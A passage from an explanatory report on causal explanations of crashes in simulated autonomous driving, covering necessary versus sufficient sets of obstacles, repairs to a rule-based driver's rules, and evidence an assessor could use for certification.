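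A sufficient explanation helps engineers reproduce a crash but may not show them how to prevent it. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to cause the crash, but so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 remain. Removing both 1 and 3 does. Yaacov and colleagues call a smallest set of obstacles whose removal prevents the crash a necessary explanation.

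They then searched for a similar scene that the car could handle, changing only the obstacles in a necessary explanation. In the simpler of two driving simulators, the search always succeeded within 400 runs. In almost every setting, the resulting scene was closer to the original than the scenes found by two other methods.

The distinction also matters when repairing rules. Suppose rule A triggered a lane change before a collision, but another matching rule would have triggered the same lane change. The reasoning path correctly shows that rule A fired, but deleting it might not have prevented the crash. To find a repair, the engineer has to change the rules and rerun the scene, as Yaacov and colleagues do with obstacles.

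Their method would be less helpful in the lane-change scene. It would show that the slow vehicle and the car on the right were together enough to cause the collision, and that removing the slow vehicle would have prevented it. But a manufacturer can't remove slow vehicles from the road. It needs to add a condition to rule A, and the method doesn't change the rules.

The two King's College papers also assume that removing one obstacle doesn't change where the others are. This assumption fails in the lane-change scene because the car on the right reacts to the first car. The papers also assume that the driver always behaves the same way in the same scene. If a driver chooses between rules at random, investigators would have to reuse the recorded random draws or compare crash probabilities over many runs.

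The two approaches would work well together for a rule-based driver. Simulated reruns can show which vehicles contributed to the crash, and the log can show how the driver applied its rules to each one. However, both papers used simulated crashes. Reconstructing a real one would also require an accurate copy of the road, vehicles and sensor readings.

### What an assessor can use for certification

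Certification is the most demanding use of reasoning paths, because the assessor has to judge how the system will drive across its whole operating domain. A collection of sensible paths can't support that judgment alone. It is more useful as evidence for narrower claims in the safety case, for example that the manufacturer can trace an unsafe action to its cause, or that an update changed only the decisions it was meant to change.

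To test the claim that faults can be traced, an assessor could plant a fault in a copy of the driver and ask the manufacturer's engineers to find it from the logs. For an update, the assessor could ask the manufacturer to list every combination of conditions in which the new rules would change the driver's behaviour, and to simulate each one. Both checks would be harder to pass than a demonstration with a few well-chosen explanations.

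The UN rules allow for this kind of evidence, but how an assessor should weigh it is unsettled. A European Commission paper of 2 October 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), includes evidence generation and tests of a safety case's suitability among the items that need further consideration.
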